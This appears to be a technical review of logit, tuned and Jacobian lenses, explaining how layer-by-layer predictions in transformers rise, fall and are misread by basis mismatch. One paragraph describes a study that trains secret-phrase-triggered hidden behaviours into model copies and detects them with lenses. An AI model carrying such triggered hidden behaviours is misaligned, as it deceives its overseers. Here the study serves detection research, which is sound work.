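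The average probability of a wrong answer can also rise. Among the mammals, the average probability of "bird" rises from 0.20 to 0.24 after the first clue, because most mammals and most birds live on land. Hart and Rinott note that this cannot happen with only two candidates. With three or more, a wrong candidate's average probability can rise and fall many times as evidence accumulates, even in an example as simple as repeated coin tosses.

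However, very steep falls should be rare for an ideal reasoner. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for any fraction δ, the chance that the truth's probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. So if the truth's probability has reached 0.75, it should later drop to 0.01 in at most one case in 75. The fall from about 0.8 to near zero for the image in the early-exit network would be very unlikely for such a reasoner.

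The comparison with a language model is loose because an ideal reasoner receives new evidence at each step, whereas a model's layers all process the same prompt. The closest equivalent to new evidence is the information that attention brings to a position from earlier in the text.

### Changes that are predictable in advance

Correct updating does rule out changes that the reasoner could have predicted. If you know that you will think "fish" more likely tomorrow, you should think it more likely now. In the example, there is a 31 per cent chance that the first clue will raise the probability of "fish" to 0.77 and a 69 per cent chance that it will lower it to 0.09. The average of these is 0.30, exactly where it started. (The truth's probability does rise on average, but the reasoner can't use this fact without knowing which candidate is true.)

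Belrose and colleagues use this point to argue against a common interpretation of the logit lens. They found that the lens consistently gives some tokens more probability, and others less, than the final layer does. Someone who knew which tokens get too little probability could bet on them at a middle layer's odds and make money in the long run. An ideal reasoner would never offer such bets. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the sequence of logit-lens predictions is not a belief that the model updates as it receives evidence.

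The tuned lens is much less biased, but its predictions may still not be rational beliefs. A lens could give "the" too much probability after verbs and too little after adjectives, yet be right on average. Later layers can also replace an early guess frequently without any predictable drift. If "the" is the top guess with a probability of 0.1, it should be wrong nine times in ten.

*DeLTa* (2025) fits a straight line to a token's logits across successive layers and uses it to predict the logits of the highest layers. The method relies on later layers tending to give the correct token a higher probability, and it improves answers to factual and reasoning questions. An ideal reasoner's final probabilities would already take this trend into account, so fitting a line could not improve them.

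*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which language models made successive predictions from artificial data, and their predictions drifted in ways inconsistent with correct updating. Those experiments compared outputs rather than layers, but they give little reason to expect better behaviour inside the network. *Belief-Trajectory Energy* (2026) nevertheless calls the sequence of logit-lens predictions a "belief trajectory" and measures how much each layer revises the prediction. Some of these revisions may only reflect differences in how well the lens suits each layer.

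### Information that a lens cannot use

A correct token can also fall in rank without the network losing any information. The vectors at all positions after one layer determine the vectors after the next, so by the data processing inequality, a layer cannot add information about the answer. The full set of vectors after the first layer therefore contains at least as much information about the answer as the full set after the last.

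Yet predictions from the last layer are far better. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, explain this kind of gap with the example of an encrypted message. In principle the message contains everything that the original text does, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from it. Decryption adds no information in the strict sense, but makes the information usable. Xu and colleagues define the usable information in $X$ about $Y$, for a set $V$ of permitted readers, as

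$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H_V(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average loss any reader in the set can achieve when predicting $Y$ from $X$, and $H_V(Y)$ is the lowest average loss any of them can achieve without $X$. For a tuned lens, $X$ is the vector at one position, and the set contains every affine map followed by the model's unembedding.

Unlike total information, usable information can go up or down with processing. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a vector may contain a lot of information in a highly nonlinear form that simple decoders can barely use. If a middle layer put the answer into such a form and a later layer converted it back, an affine lens would show the correct token's probability falling and then recovering, even though the answer was present throughout.

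A lens can also predict worse than a fixed guess that ignores the vector. Xu and colleagues require the set of readers to include some that ignore $X$, which guarantees that usable information is never negative. A tuned lens can meet this requirement by multiplying the vector by zero and always predicting from overall word frequencies. The logit lens has no adjustable parameters, so at some layers its average loss may be higher than that of a fixed guess. The guarantee covers only averages, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that usable information can be negative for a single example, where the reader would have predicted better by ignoring the input.

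Lenses read one position at a time, and a single position can gain information in the strict sense because attention brings it in from earlier positions. Little of the prompt is lost in the process. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in a standard transformer, different prompts almost always produce different vectors at the last position. In billions of comparisons across six models, they found no two prompts with the same vector. They could also reconstruct a prompt exactly from one layer's vectors at all positions.

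In principle, the vector at the last position identifies the whole prompt. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes the same distinction as Xu and colleagues: only one input fits the vectors, but finding it efficiently is difficult. Even so, a reader who recovered "The capital of Illinois is" from an early layer would still need to know the capital, which the model may add only in later layers. A poor rank in the middle of the network therefore means that this lens could not read the answer from this vector. The answer may be missing or present in another form.

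### Rank is a contest

A token's rank can get worse even when a layer raises its logit. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 2 and three other tokens each have a logit of 1. The next layer raises the correct token's logit to 3 and the other three to 4. The correct token drops from rank 1 to rank 4, and if these are the only tokens, its probability falls from 0.48 to 0.11.

A layer can also improve the answer's rank while lowering its logit, if it lowers the logits of rival tokens more. Ranks and probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, because adding the same amount to every logit changes neither. So we can't tell from a fall in rank alone whether a layer lowered the answer's logit or raised those of its rivals.

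### Tempting wrong answers that lead at first

*Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025) compares the correct answer to a question with one tempting wrong answer, to test whether models, like people, favour the wrong one before settling on the right one. For example, many people would say that the capital of Illinois is Chicago, when it is Springfield.

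Hu and colleagues tested 18 language models from six families, ranging from 124 million to 405 billion parameters. The questions covered capitals, animal categories, gender stereotypes and logical arguments. Some had a tempting wrong answer, such as "fish" for a whale, and others had a less tempting one, such as "mammal" for a salmon. At each layer, they used the logit lens to measure the correct answer's lead, defined as its log probability minus that of the wrong answer. This equals the difference between the two answers' logits, so the logits of other tokens do not affect it.

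Their "change of mind" score is zero if the correct answer leads at every layer. Otherwise it measures how much of the wrong answer's biggest lead has disappeared by the final layer. For example, if that lead peaks at 3, the score is 3 if the wrong answer finally loses and 2 if it finally wins by 1. A second measure, "time to decision", is the layer from which the correct answer stays ahead.

The correct answer generally took a lasting lead later when there was a tempting wrong answer. Change-of-mind scores were generally higher too, except on the questions about gender stereotypes and logic. On the questions about capitals with a tempting wrong answer, the smallest model, GPT-2, favoured the wrong city throughout. The mid-sized OLMo-2 13B favoured the wrong city at intermediate layers and the right one later, and the largest model, Llama-3.1 405B, favoured the right one throughout. All three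 consistently favoured the right city when the alternative was not tempting. Results were similar with the tuned lens for the models that had one.

A high score shows that a rival led at some layer, but not that the correct answer's lead ever fell. If that lead is −3, −2, 0 and then 1, it rises at every step and the score is still 3. Mid-sized models also tended to have higher scores on questions without a tempting rival, so the score must also reflect something else. For capitals, part of the effect may come from word frequency. A big city's name appears in more text, so "Chicago" is a reasonable first guess before the model has made full use of the word "capital".

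Hu and colleagues then compared the models with people, who typed the names of capitals, chose between two answers or moved a mouse towards the right category. In many cases, adding measures from across the layers predicted people's accuracy and response times better than the final layer's output alone. The intermediate predictions would be unlikely to help if they were only noise from the lens. Word frequency could again explain part of the match, since both people and models may be biased towards familiar names.

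## How much of the change comes from the way the layers are read?

A correct token can also fall in rank because the lens misreads the vector. The logit lens scores every layer with the unembedding, which training has fitted to the last layer only. Only the last layers have to line up with the unembedding. In a middle layer, the model can store a concept along whatever direction suits the next step of the computation, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explains.

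Representational drift is the gradual change in how successive layers encode the same information. Basis mismatch is the error from reading an earlier layer with directions that are right only for the last one. If this error shrank steadily with depth, it would delay the correct token's rise but not reverse it. The error can make the token fall and then recover only if it grows at one layer and shrinks at a later one.

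### A dip without any loss of evidence

Suppose the last layer reads the right answer along the direction (1, 0) and a rival along (0, 1), so the right answer's logit is the first number in the vector and the rival's is the second. An early layer leaves the vector at (1.0, 0.2). The next layer adds 0.5 to the first number, based on further evidence for the answer. It also adds an offset of (0, 1.5), as it does for every input. A later layer subtracts the offset.

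| | Vector | Answer's logit | Rival's logit | Answer's probability | Answer's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | (1.0, 0.2) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Middle layer | (1.5, 1.7) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.45 | 2 |
| Late layer | (1.5, 0.2) | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.79 | 1 |
| Middle layer, offset subtracted | (1.5, 0.2) | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.79 | 1 |

The answer drops to second place and then recovers, even though the evidence for it never decreases. Every prompt receives the same offset, so it carries no information about this one. Subtracting the offset from the middle vector removes the drop.

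Subtracting a constant doesn't fix every mismatch. Imagine instead that the middle layer stores the two numbers in the opposite order. A prompt that favours the answer by 1.5 to 0.2 then has the vector (0.2, 1.5), and a prompt that favours the rival by the same margin has (1.5, 0.2). The logit lens gets both prompts wrong. Any constant that raises the answer enough to correct one prompt makes the other worse. A matrix that swaps the numbers back corrects both:

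$$\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\ 1.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.5\\ 0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

### Where the logit lens goes wrong

The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, but Belrose and colleagues found that it does much worse on several other models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token is often the input token, the one the model has just read, in more than half of the layers. This may be partly because the original token vector stays in the residual stream until some layer cancels it. Repeating the input token can produce a false reversal. If the text contains "very very", the lens may rank the second "very" first in an early layer only because it is repeating the first. If the word then loses first place and regains it, the model seems to have dropped a correct prediction that it had not yet made.

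Nostalgebraist devised a more forgiving version of the logit lens for the GPT-Neo models, which passes an intermediate layer's vector through the model's last layer before applying the unembedding. On a sample passage, this version gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B.

The lens is also biased towards some tokens, which is a premise of the argument about exploitable bets. To measure the bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large body of text, once for the lens and once for the final output, and took the KL divergence between the two averages. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. At 4 bits, the lens gives the tokens that the model predicts about one-sixteenth of the probability that the final output gives them, on a geometric average. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B,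 which is 75 times larger, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

If the method used to read the layers has a bias that fades with depth, the probabilities it gives will change even when the model's prediction doesn't. Gupta and colleagues found that the logit lens gives common tokens far too little probability in the early layers of Pythia-6.9B. As this error shrinks, common tokens gain probability and rarer ones must lose it on average. A rare but correct word could therefore lose probability over several layers even though those layers added no evidence against it.

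Belrose and colleagues trace these failures partly to "rogue dimensions", a handful of positions in the vector whose values vary far more than the rest. Suppose a vector of 1,600 numbers has one entry of 120 while the others have a size of about 1. The final normalisation divides every entry by their root mean square, which the large entry has raised from about 1 to about 3.2. The other entries shrink to about 0.3, while the large one is still about 38. Tokens whose unembedding rows have a high value at that position then rise in the ranking, and they fall again if a later layer reduces the large entry.

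Drift remains even without the rogue dimensions. A covariance matrix records how much each number in the vector varies across texts and which numbers vary together, so two layers that encode information the same way should have similar matrices. In Pythia-12B, layer 4 introduces two rogue dimensions that dominate the comparison. After Belrose and colleagues removed them, the similarity between layers fell smoothly with distance. In many models the matrix also changes sharply at the final layer, the only layer that the unembedding fits.

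### Building the tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects these errors in two steps. The logit lens counts the remaining layers' additions as zero, but if they are far from zero on average, the result is a vector unlike any that the final normalisation and unembedding normally receive. Belrose and colleagues therefore first replace zero with a constant vector $b_l$, which they learn separately for each layer:

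$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l + b_l)$$

In the example with the offset, $b_l$ at the middle layer would be (0, −1.5). The other step is a matrix $A_l$ that translates the directions in use at layer $l$ into those that the final layer expects, as the swap did above:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

Belrose and colleagues train $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimise the average KL divergence between the model's final output and the lens's output, keeping the model frozen. They could have trained the lens to predict the true next token instead, but it might then have learned things about language that the model hasn't. Training the lens to match the model's output, including its mistakes, doesn't reward such learning.

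The tuned lens reuses the model's own unembedding, which also keeps the lens small. For the largest GPT-2, $A_l$ has about 2.6 million entries, while a new unembedding for each layer would have about 80 million. Belrose and colleagues found that new unembeddings took longer to train and often predicted worse. Each $A_l$ starts as the identity matrix, so the tuned lens is the same as the logit lens before training. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of lenses took less than an hour on a server with eight GPUs.

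The standard measure of accuracy here is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the predictions are as uncertain as an even choice among 20 tokens. In the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens throughout the network, and its perplexity fell with depth. Its curves were also more similar across model sizes than the logit lens's, and its bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B was much smaller.

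If the lens matrices correct for drift, a lens trained for one layer should still work on layers that encode information in a similar way. Belrose and colleagues tested this on Pythia-12B by applying each layer's lens to every other layer and recording how much the loss rose. It rose only a little between neighbouring layers. The increase had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the similarity of the two layers' covariance matrices, so lenses tended to transfer worse between layers whose encodings differed more. Lenses also transferred worse from layers with rogue dimensions to layers without them than in the opposite direction.

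Fine-tuning, by contrast, hardly changes the encoding. Belrose and colleagues trained a lens on LLaMA-13B and applied it to Vicuna-13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On chat conversations, this lens matched Vicuna's output about as well as one trained on Vicuna itself.

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues developed a similar method at the same time in *Jump to Conclusions* (2023). They used linear regression to find the matrix that best predicts the last layer's vector from an earlier layer's vector. Unlike the tuned lens, this method fits the vectors rather than the output probabilities, and it has no constant term. At every layer up to layer 44 of a 48-layer GPT-2, the top token matched the model's final top token over 20 percentage points more often with this mapping than with a direct reading.

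Yom Din and colleagues found an even larger gap in BERT, a model that fills in blanks. For "aldridge had shoulder surgery in ____", a direct reading halfway through the network gave "cyclist" and "emergencies" among its top tokens. The mapped vector gave "2009" and "2008", and the model's final choice was "september". They also judged by hand whether the top five tokens at each layer fitted the context of 50 sentences. With the mapping, 85.4 per cent did, compared with 52.8 per cent for a direct reading. Any method that aims at the final output will tend to agree with it, so it is useful to check separately whether a token such as "2009" makes sense in the sentence.

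### Which reversals survive a better lens?

Several of the main findings persist with the tuned lens, whereas most reversals should disappear with it if basis mismatch caused them. Balogh's count of lost predictions in GPT-2 Small comes from the tuned lens, as does the finding that Pythia switches among the option letters. Hu and colleagues' results on tempting wrong answers were similar with either lens, and Belrose and colleagues reproduced overthinking with the tuned lens on prompts that contain false worked examples.

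These results make it unlikely that mismatch explains every reversal, but they don't establish what share it explains. Measuring that share would require following the same tokens with the logit lens and a tuned lens, then counting the reversals that appear only with the logit lens. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of whether open models can stand in for closed ones, includes a small comparison of the two methods. Replacing the logit lens with tuned lenses made little difference to its layer-by-layer curves on 100 yes-or-no questions. The comparison used one random seed and only some of the layers, and it covered averages rather than single trajectories.

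The choice of lens has more effect on how early a prediction becomes visible. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces how a model continues Dickens's "best of times" with "worst". With the logit lens, the parts of the network that promote "worst" appear only in layers 9 to 11, and everything earlier looks like noise. With the tuned lens, a unit in layer 3 already promotes "worst", and one in layer 5 decodes to "opposite". The deepest layers look much the same with either lens.

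The lens also affects when a prediction appears to settle. Belrose and colleagues measured the prediction depth of multiple-choice questions in Pythia-12B, meaning the layer at which the model's answer settles, and compared it with how late in training the answer became fixed. One would expect questions that the model learned late to settle late in the network too. With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on all 11 tasks reported. With the logit lens, it was weaker on eight tasks and negative on two of those eight. The negative correlations were −0.34 on a test of whether two questions mean the same thing (0.59 with the tuned lens) and −0.10 on a test of whether a passage answers a question (0.41 with the tuned lens). On such tasks, the layer at which the answer settles under the logit lens may have little to do with how hard the question is. On the other three tasks, however, the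 logit lens gave the stronger correlation.

The same models can show a smooth curve with one readout and a dip with another. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, the tuned lens shows the predictions of protein models moving steadily closer to the final output. The paper also scores each layer on how well it predicts the effects of mutations. These scores dipped and then recovered in the middle layers of some smaller models, and occasionally in the early layers of larger ones. The paper suggests that the dips reflect a short phase of adjustment. But the scores were calculated with the model's own output head, without the tuned correction, so basis mismatch could also explain the dips. Scoring the mutations again with the tuned lens would help decide between the two explanations.

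### What a trained lens can hide or add

A trained lens can also introduce errors. In the earlier example with the offset, suppose that the middle layer adds (0, 1.5) on only 80 per cent of prompts, and that a later layer removes it. The average offset is now (0, 1.2). On a prompt that received the offset, a lens that subtracts this average turns (1.5, 1.7) into (1.5, 0.5), which puts the answer first. The lens therefore does not show that the network raised the rival above the answer on that prompt and later lowered it again.

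For a prompt that never received the offset, the same correction turns (1.5, 0.2) into (1.5, −1.0). The answer's probability then appears to drop from 0.92 at the middle layer to 0.79 at the end. This time the lens creates a decline that did not happen in the network. A full tuned lens could avoid some of these errors if other numbers in the vector indicated which prompts had received the offset, but it must still use the same matrix and constant for every text.

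A trained lens may also reach the answer before the network does. For example, a middle vector might store "France" and "capital city" in separate directions, which a later layer combines into "Paris". The lens can learn that vectors with both features usually lead to "Paris" and rank it first before that layer. Training the lens to match the model's own output rewards it for anticipating later layers in this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that the learned maps may obscure intermediate steps and give predictions that resemble the final output, and the tuned lens does sometimes skip steps that the model computes but that never appear in its output.

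An affine lens can weight and add the numbers in a vector but cannot multiply them together, which limits how much it can compute by itself. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) studied a model that makes predictions from tables. When the task was to calculate $a + b \cdot c$, a linear probe (a linear map trained on the correct answers) could recover the result from layer 5, while the model's own readout converged to it only around layer 8. The probe could not have multiplied $b$ by $c$ if the vector had merely stored the two numbers separately, so the network had probably done most of the multiplication by layer 5. The study found a similar gap for tasks where the answer is a weighted sum of the inputs, but there the probe could have computed the sum itself.

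The paper interprets the gap between layers 5 and 8 as a sign that the model uses its layers inefficiently. Basis mismatch could also explain the gap, since the model may have the answer at layer 5 but need three more layers to put it into a form that its output can use. The probe also became less accurate at the last layer, even though the model uses that layer to answer.

The tuned lens is trained to pull every layer's prediction towards the final one, so it will tend to miss cases where a middle layer favours the right answer and later layers regularly lower its probability. If such a case shows up anyway, it is stronger evidence than it would be from a method without this bias. For the same reason, a smooth tuned-lens curve is weaker evidence that the predictions change smoothly. Unusual prompts need extra care because the lens learned its corrections from ordinary text, and the average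 offset may be different on those prompts.

### When two readouts of one vector disagree

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest demonstration that a readout can produce reversals. It studied Huginn-3.5B, a model that reuses its layers. The text passes through two opening blocks (ordinary transformer layers), then repeatedly through the same four blocks, and finally through two closing blocks called the coda. With 16 cycles, the text passes through 68 blocks.

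Lu and colleagues decoded the vector after each block with the logit lens and with what they call the coda lens, which runs the vector through the coda before applying the unembedding. They gave the model 100 short arithmetic problems, such as (9 + 8) × 2, and tracked the average rank of the token it finally predicted.

The predicted token's rank swung sharply up and down in every cycle under both lenses, but in nearly opposite patterns. Under the logit lens, the token ranked well after most blocks and fell far down after the fourth, whereas under the coda lens it ranked well after the fourth and poorly after most of the others. For one vector from the fourth block, the top tokens under the logit lens included "unity", "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens gave "6", "5", "1", "7" and "2". After the first block, the logit lens gave mostly numbers, and the coda lens gave words such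 as "answer" and "clarification".

The network can't have both lost and kept its prediction in the same vector. For the fourth block, the coda lens is more reliable because the model applies the coda to that block's output when it stops. If the model ran for only five cycles, the coda lens's prediction after the fifth would be the model's actual output. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth block encodes information differently because its output has to work as input to both the coda and the first block of the next cycle.

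When Lu and colleagues read only one block per cycle, choosing the best block for each lens, the large swings disappeared. On 67 problems that the model got right, the answer rose quickly in the first few cycles. A smaller change remained at around the sixth cycle, when the final answer and the intermediate result (the 6 in 2 × 3 + 1) swapped places in most examples. They suggest that the model may be re-evaluating the answer at that point, but they did not test this.

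Huginn is an extreme case. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own weights and neighbouring layers usually encode information in similar ways, so we shouldn't expect such regular swings. But the experiment shows that averaging doesn't protect against basis mismatch. Averaging tends to cancel random errors, but this error came at the same block on every problem, so it remained in the average over 100 problems.

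### Measuring the correction instead of training it

The Jacobian lens avoids the incentive to anticipate the answer because nobody trains it to match the output. Its matrix, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages over a thousand texts, records the measured effects of small changes:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

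Here $t$ is the position of the change and $t'$ is the position of its effect. If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens.

The Jacobian lens can correct a swap or rotation of directions, but not the simple offset in the first example. A layer that subtracts (0, 1.5) from every vector passes on any small change in its input unchanged, so its matrix of effects is the identity. The Jacobian lens would therefore give the same reading as the logit lens, and the false dip would remain. The tuned lens would remove the dip because it has a constant term. Because the Jacobian and tuned lenses make different errors, agreement between them is useful evidence.

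The Jacobian lens works better for some models and purposes than for others. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, it revealed the intermediate concepts in a problem better than the logit lens and the tuned lens did, even when averaged over only 10 texts. But its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of that model, so a reversal there would mean little. *U-Space* (2026) uses the lens to study uncertainty. It reads every model two-thirds of the way through because early readings are noisy and the last layers mostly encode the output token. It also describes a newer variant, the R-Lens, which limits the build-up of errors in the calculation and gives clearer readings of early layers.

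The result was the opposite on GPT-2. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a blog post by a self-described beginner, measures how highly each lens ranks the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens ranked it higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. In the early layers of GPT-2 Small, the Jacobian lens typically ranked the token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it around 43rd or better. The post used at most 150 texts, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The results show that a more sophisticated lens can be worse at recovering the next-token prediction, but they don't contradict the results on Claude, because the test didn't measure intermediate concepts.

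The same post shows how a lens can get good ranks without reading anything from the prompt. When the author kept only the largest 1 per cent of the entries in the Jacobian, the lens beat the logit lens at seven of the 11 layers. But it produced only nine different top tokens across all 60 prompts, all fillers such as commas and spaces. Most of the remaining entries came from GPT-2's rogue dimensions. Common tokens are often the right answer, so a lens that always ranks them highly scores well.

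Petrowitsch and colleagues compared lenses on a more recent model, Qwen3.5-4B. They trained hidden behaviours into copies of the model, such as turning the conversation to a certain topic whenever a secret phrase appears. Then they decoded the difference in weights between each altered copy and the original, and checked how highly a word for the hidden behaviour ranked. In 10 of 12 settings, the Jacobian lens typically ranked the word higher within single layers than the logit lens did. When they combined all the layers, the Jacobian lens was rarely better, because it raised the same unrelated tokens at many layers. A refined version, the J++-lens, beat the logit lens in all 12 settings. For differences in activations rather than weights, both Jacobian methods gave mixed results. These experiments don't track how predictions change with depth, but they suggest that basis mismatch still affects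 current models and that correcting for it can add errors that recur from layer to layer.

Better alignment with the output also helps little when a vector isn't a prediction of the next word. *LatentLens* (2026) examines how language models process images, which reach the model as a series of vectors alongside the text. The paper trained tuned lenses on about 1.15 million of these image vectors in four combinations of language model and image encoder, then measured what share of the vectors each method could decode into something interpretable. The tuned lens beat the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points in one combination and did worse in the other three. The paper's own method, also called LatentLens, did far better than both in all four. The image vectors evidently contained content that could be put into words, but matching them to the model's next-token output was a poor way to find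 it.

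## Do middle layers hold something other than the next word?

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a person would probably think of a spider first and then recall that spiders have eight legs. If a model works in the same order, then at some layers it has identified the spider but not yet the number. A lens that reads those layers correctly should rank "8" poorly. The poor rank would reflect an unfinished calculation rather than an error by the lens or the model.

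This would explain why the top token often changes with depth. It may not explain why a correct answer ranks high and then drops at later layers, since the model would have to work out the answer before losing it.

### English words on the way to Chinese ones

The best-known early evidence comes from translation experiments in *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024). The study used Llama-2, a family of Meta models whose training text was about 90 per cent English and 0.13 per cent Chinese. The models translated French, German and Russian words into Chinese. Each prompt gave four words with their translations, then a fifth word without one. If the fifth word was the French "fleur" (flower), the next token should be "花". In two other tasks, the models repeated a Chinese word or filled a gap in a Chinese sentence.

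The researchers used 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary and whose English translations are also single tokens. They could therefore use the logit lens to read the probabilities of, for example, "花" and "flower" at every layer.

On the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither the English word nor the Chinese word had any noticeable probability in the first half of the network. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined. The Chinese word's probability grew slowly, overtook the English word's and rose steeply over the last five layers. The pattern was the same in models with 32, 40 and 80 layers, and initial tests on Mistral-7B, a model from another company, gave similar results.

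These curves are averages over as many as 353 prompts, and they show a reversal only for the English word. The correct word's average probability grew slowly and then quickly, without falling along the way, even though the top token would change from wrong to right.

When the models only had to repeat a Chinese word, its probability rose alongside that of the English word. In the other languages tested, the English word's probability still rose first. Wendler and colleagues suspect that this difference is related to how the model splits words into tokens. All of their Chinese words were single tokens, but only 13 per cent of their Russian words were, and the detour through English seems weaker when the target word has its own token.

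### Does the model think in English?

Wendler and colleagues reject the simple version of a claim already made in some popular accounts, that language models think in English and translate at the last moment. In the 80-layer model, they measured how closely the residual stream lines up with the rows of the unembedding, relative to how closely those rows line up with one another. This ratio was about 20 per cent through layer 70, including the layers where English led, and rose to about 30 per cent as Chinese overtook it. Most of the middle-layer vector therefore lay in directions that have little effect on the next-token scores. We would expect a closer match if the model had produced an English word and then translated it.

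They propose instead that the middle layers hold a concept that belongs to no particular language. Because the model learned mostly from English text, the concept lies closer to the English word's row than to the Chinese word's. The final layers then turn the concept into a word in the required language.

Suppose, for example, that the first number in the vector represents the concept (positive for flower, negative for mountain), the second represents the language (negative for English, positive for Chinese), and the third holds other information that the unembedding ignores. The unembedding's rows are (1.2, −1, 0) for "flower", (1, 1, 0) for "花", (−1.2, −1, 0) for "mountain", and (−1, 1, 0) for "山".

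| | Vector | Logit of "flower" | Logit of "花" | Probability of "flower" | Probability of "花" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | (0, 0, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Middle layer | (3, 0, 2) | 3.6 | 3.0 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Late layer | (3, 2, 0) | 1.6 | 5.0 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The language entry is zero at the middle layer, and "flower" leads there only because its row has a slightly larger concept entry. The late layer adds the language without changing the concept. The probability of "花" rises at every step.

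This account is an interpretation of the measurements. Wendler and colleagues did not test it by changing the middle-layer vectors, and they say they know little about how the proposed concept space is structured. Their tasks were deliberately simple, and the logit lens can find a concept only if its direction resembles an output token's.

### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens addresses the last of these problems, a case of basis mismatch, by measuring how the remaining layers transform small changes to a vector. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026).

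The lens's matrix is an average of many Jacobians, each for one layer and one position in one text. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of a Jacobian is the change in the $i$th number of a final-layer vector per unit of change in the $j$th number of the middle vector.

The Jacobian for a single text mixes the general effect of a direction with the use that this text makes of it. In a question about capitals, for example, strengthening the direction for "France" might raise the score of "Paris", and in a question about money it might raise "euro". Averaging over many texts should largely remove these particular effects and leave what they have in common, which is a tendency to say "France". The 1,000 texts that Gurnee and colleagues used are 128 tokens long and come from material similar to the model's training data. With the averaged matrix $J_l$ for each layer, the lens is

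$$\text{JacobianLens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(J_l h_l)\big)$$

The average includes later positions because a model may prepare a word well before outputting it. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night," and the model completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The Jacobian lens ranked "fight" highly at the start of the second line, where the next token was the beginning of "Prepared". We would not expect a lens that covered only the next token to rank "fight" highly there.

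Gurnee and colleagues report that their main findings also hold for versions of the lens that count only the present position. But one of the outside experts Anthropic invited to comment on the paper thought that the present-only version scored only a little better than the logit lens, and that most of the measured gain therefore comes from the later positions.

The published code differs from the formula in some details. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that it adds up the effects on later positions instead of averaging them, and that it skips the first 16 positions of each text, where the vectors are unusual. For Sonnet 4.5, the calculation also stops one layer before the end, because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier.

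### From noise to concepts to output

Gurnee and colleagues read 25 evenly spaced layers and number them from 0 to 100, so that layer 50 is halfway through the network. In Sonnet 4.5, the readings are noisy until about layer 38. From there to about layer 92, the top tokens often name concepts that appear neither in the text nor in the model's next output. In the last few layers, the readings shift to predicting the next token.

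In one test, researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They applied the lens at "ook", a token inside "crookedly". At middle layers, the top tokens included "fruit", "imagine" and "orange". In the final layers, the top token became "edly", which completes the word.

Statistics over many texts show the same pattern. The model's next token is almost never among the lens's top tokens in the early layers. Its frequency among them rises slowly through the middle layers, then sharply in the last few. In the middle layers, the top token also tends to stay the same from one position to the next, as we would expect if the lens were decoding a topic rather than a series of guesses about the next word.

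The method itself partly causes the turn towards the next token. After the last layer, no attention remains to carry a change to later positions, so the lens can read only the output at the current position. But the method can't be the whole explanation, because the Chinese words in Llama-2 also surged in the last few layers under the logit lens, which never takes later positions into account.

The early layers may look noisy because they contain no concepts that the model could put into words, or because the lens fails to read the concepts they do contain. To look for a change at the same depth without using the lens, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name in the input with a blend of the vectors for two countries, and measured how closely the residual stream resembled each one. In the early layers, the residual stream followed the proportions of the blend. From around layer 38,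 it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them as the blend changed. This suggests that the network processes its input differently from about that depth, but it doesn't rule out concepts in earlier layers that the lens can't read.

### One calculation through the layers

The clearest sequence of steps comes from an arithmetic problem. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it correctly completed with 49. Solving it step by step means adding 4 and 17 to get 21, doubling that to get 42, and adding 7.

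In roughly the first third of the network, none of the three numbers stood out. Their ranks then improved together until around layer 71, where they separated. 21 reached rank 1 first, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed this order, since changing each number affected the answer at the same depths where the number appeared in the lens.

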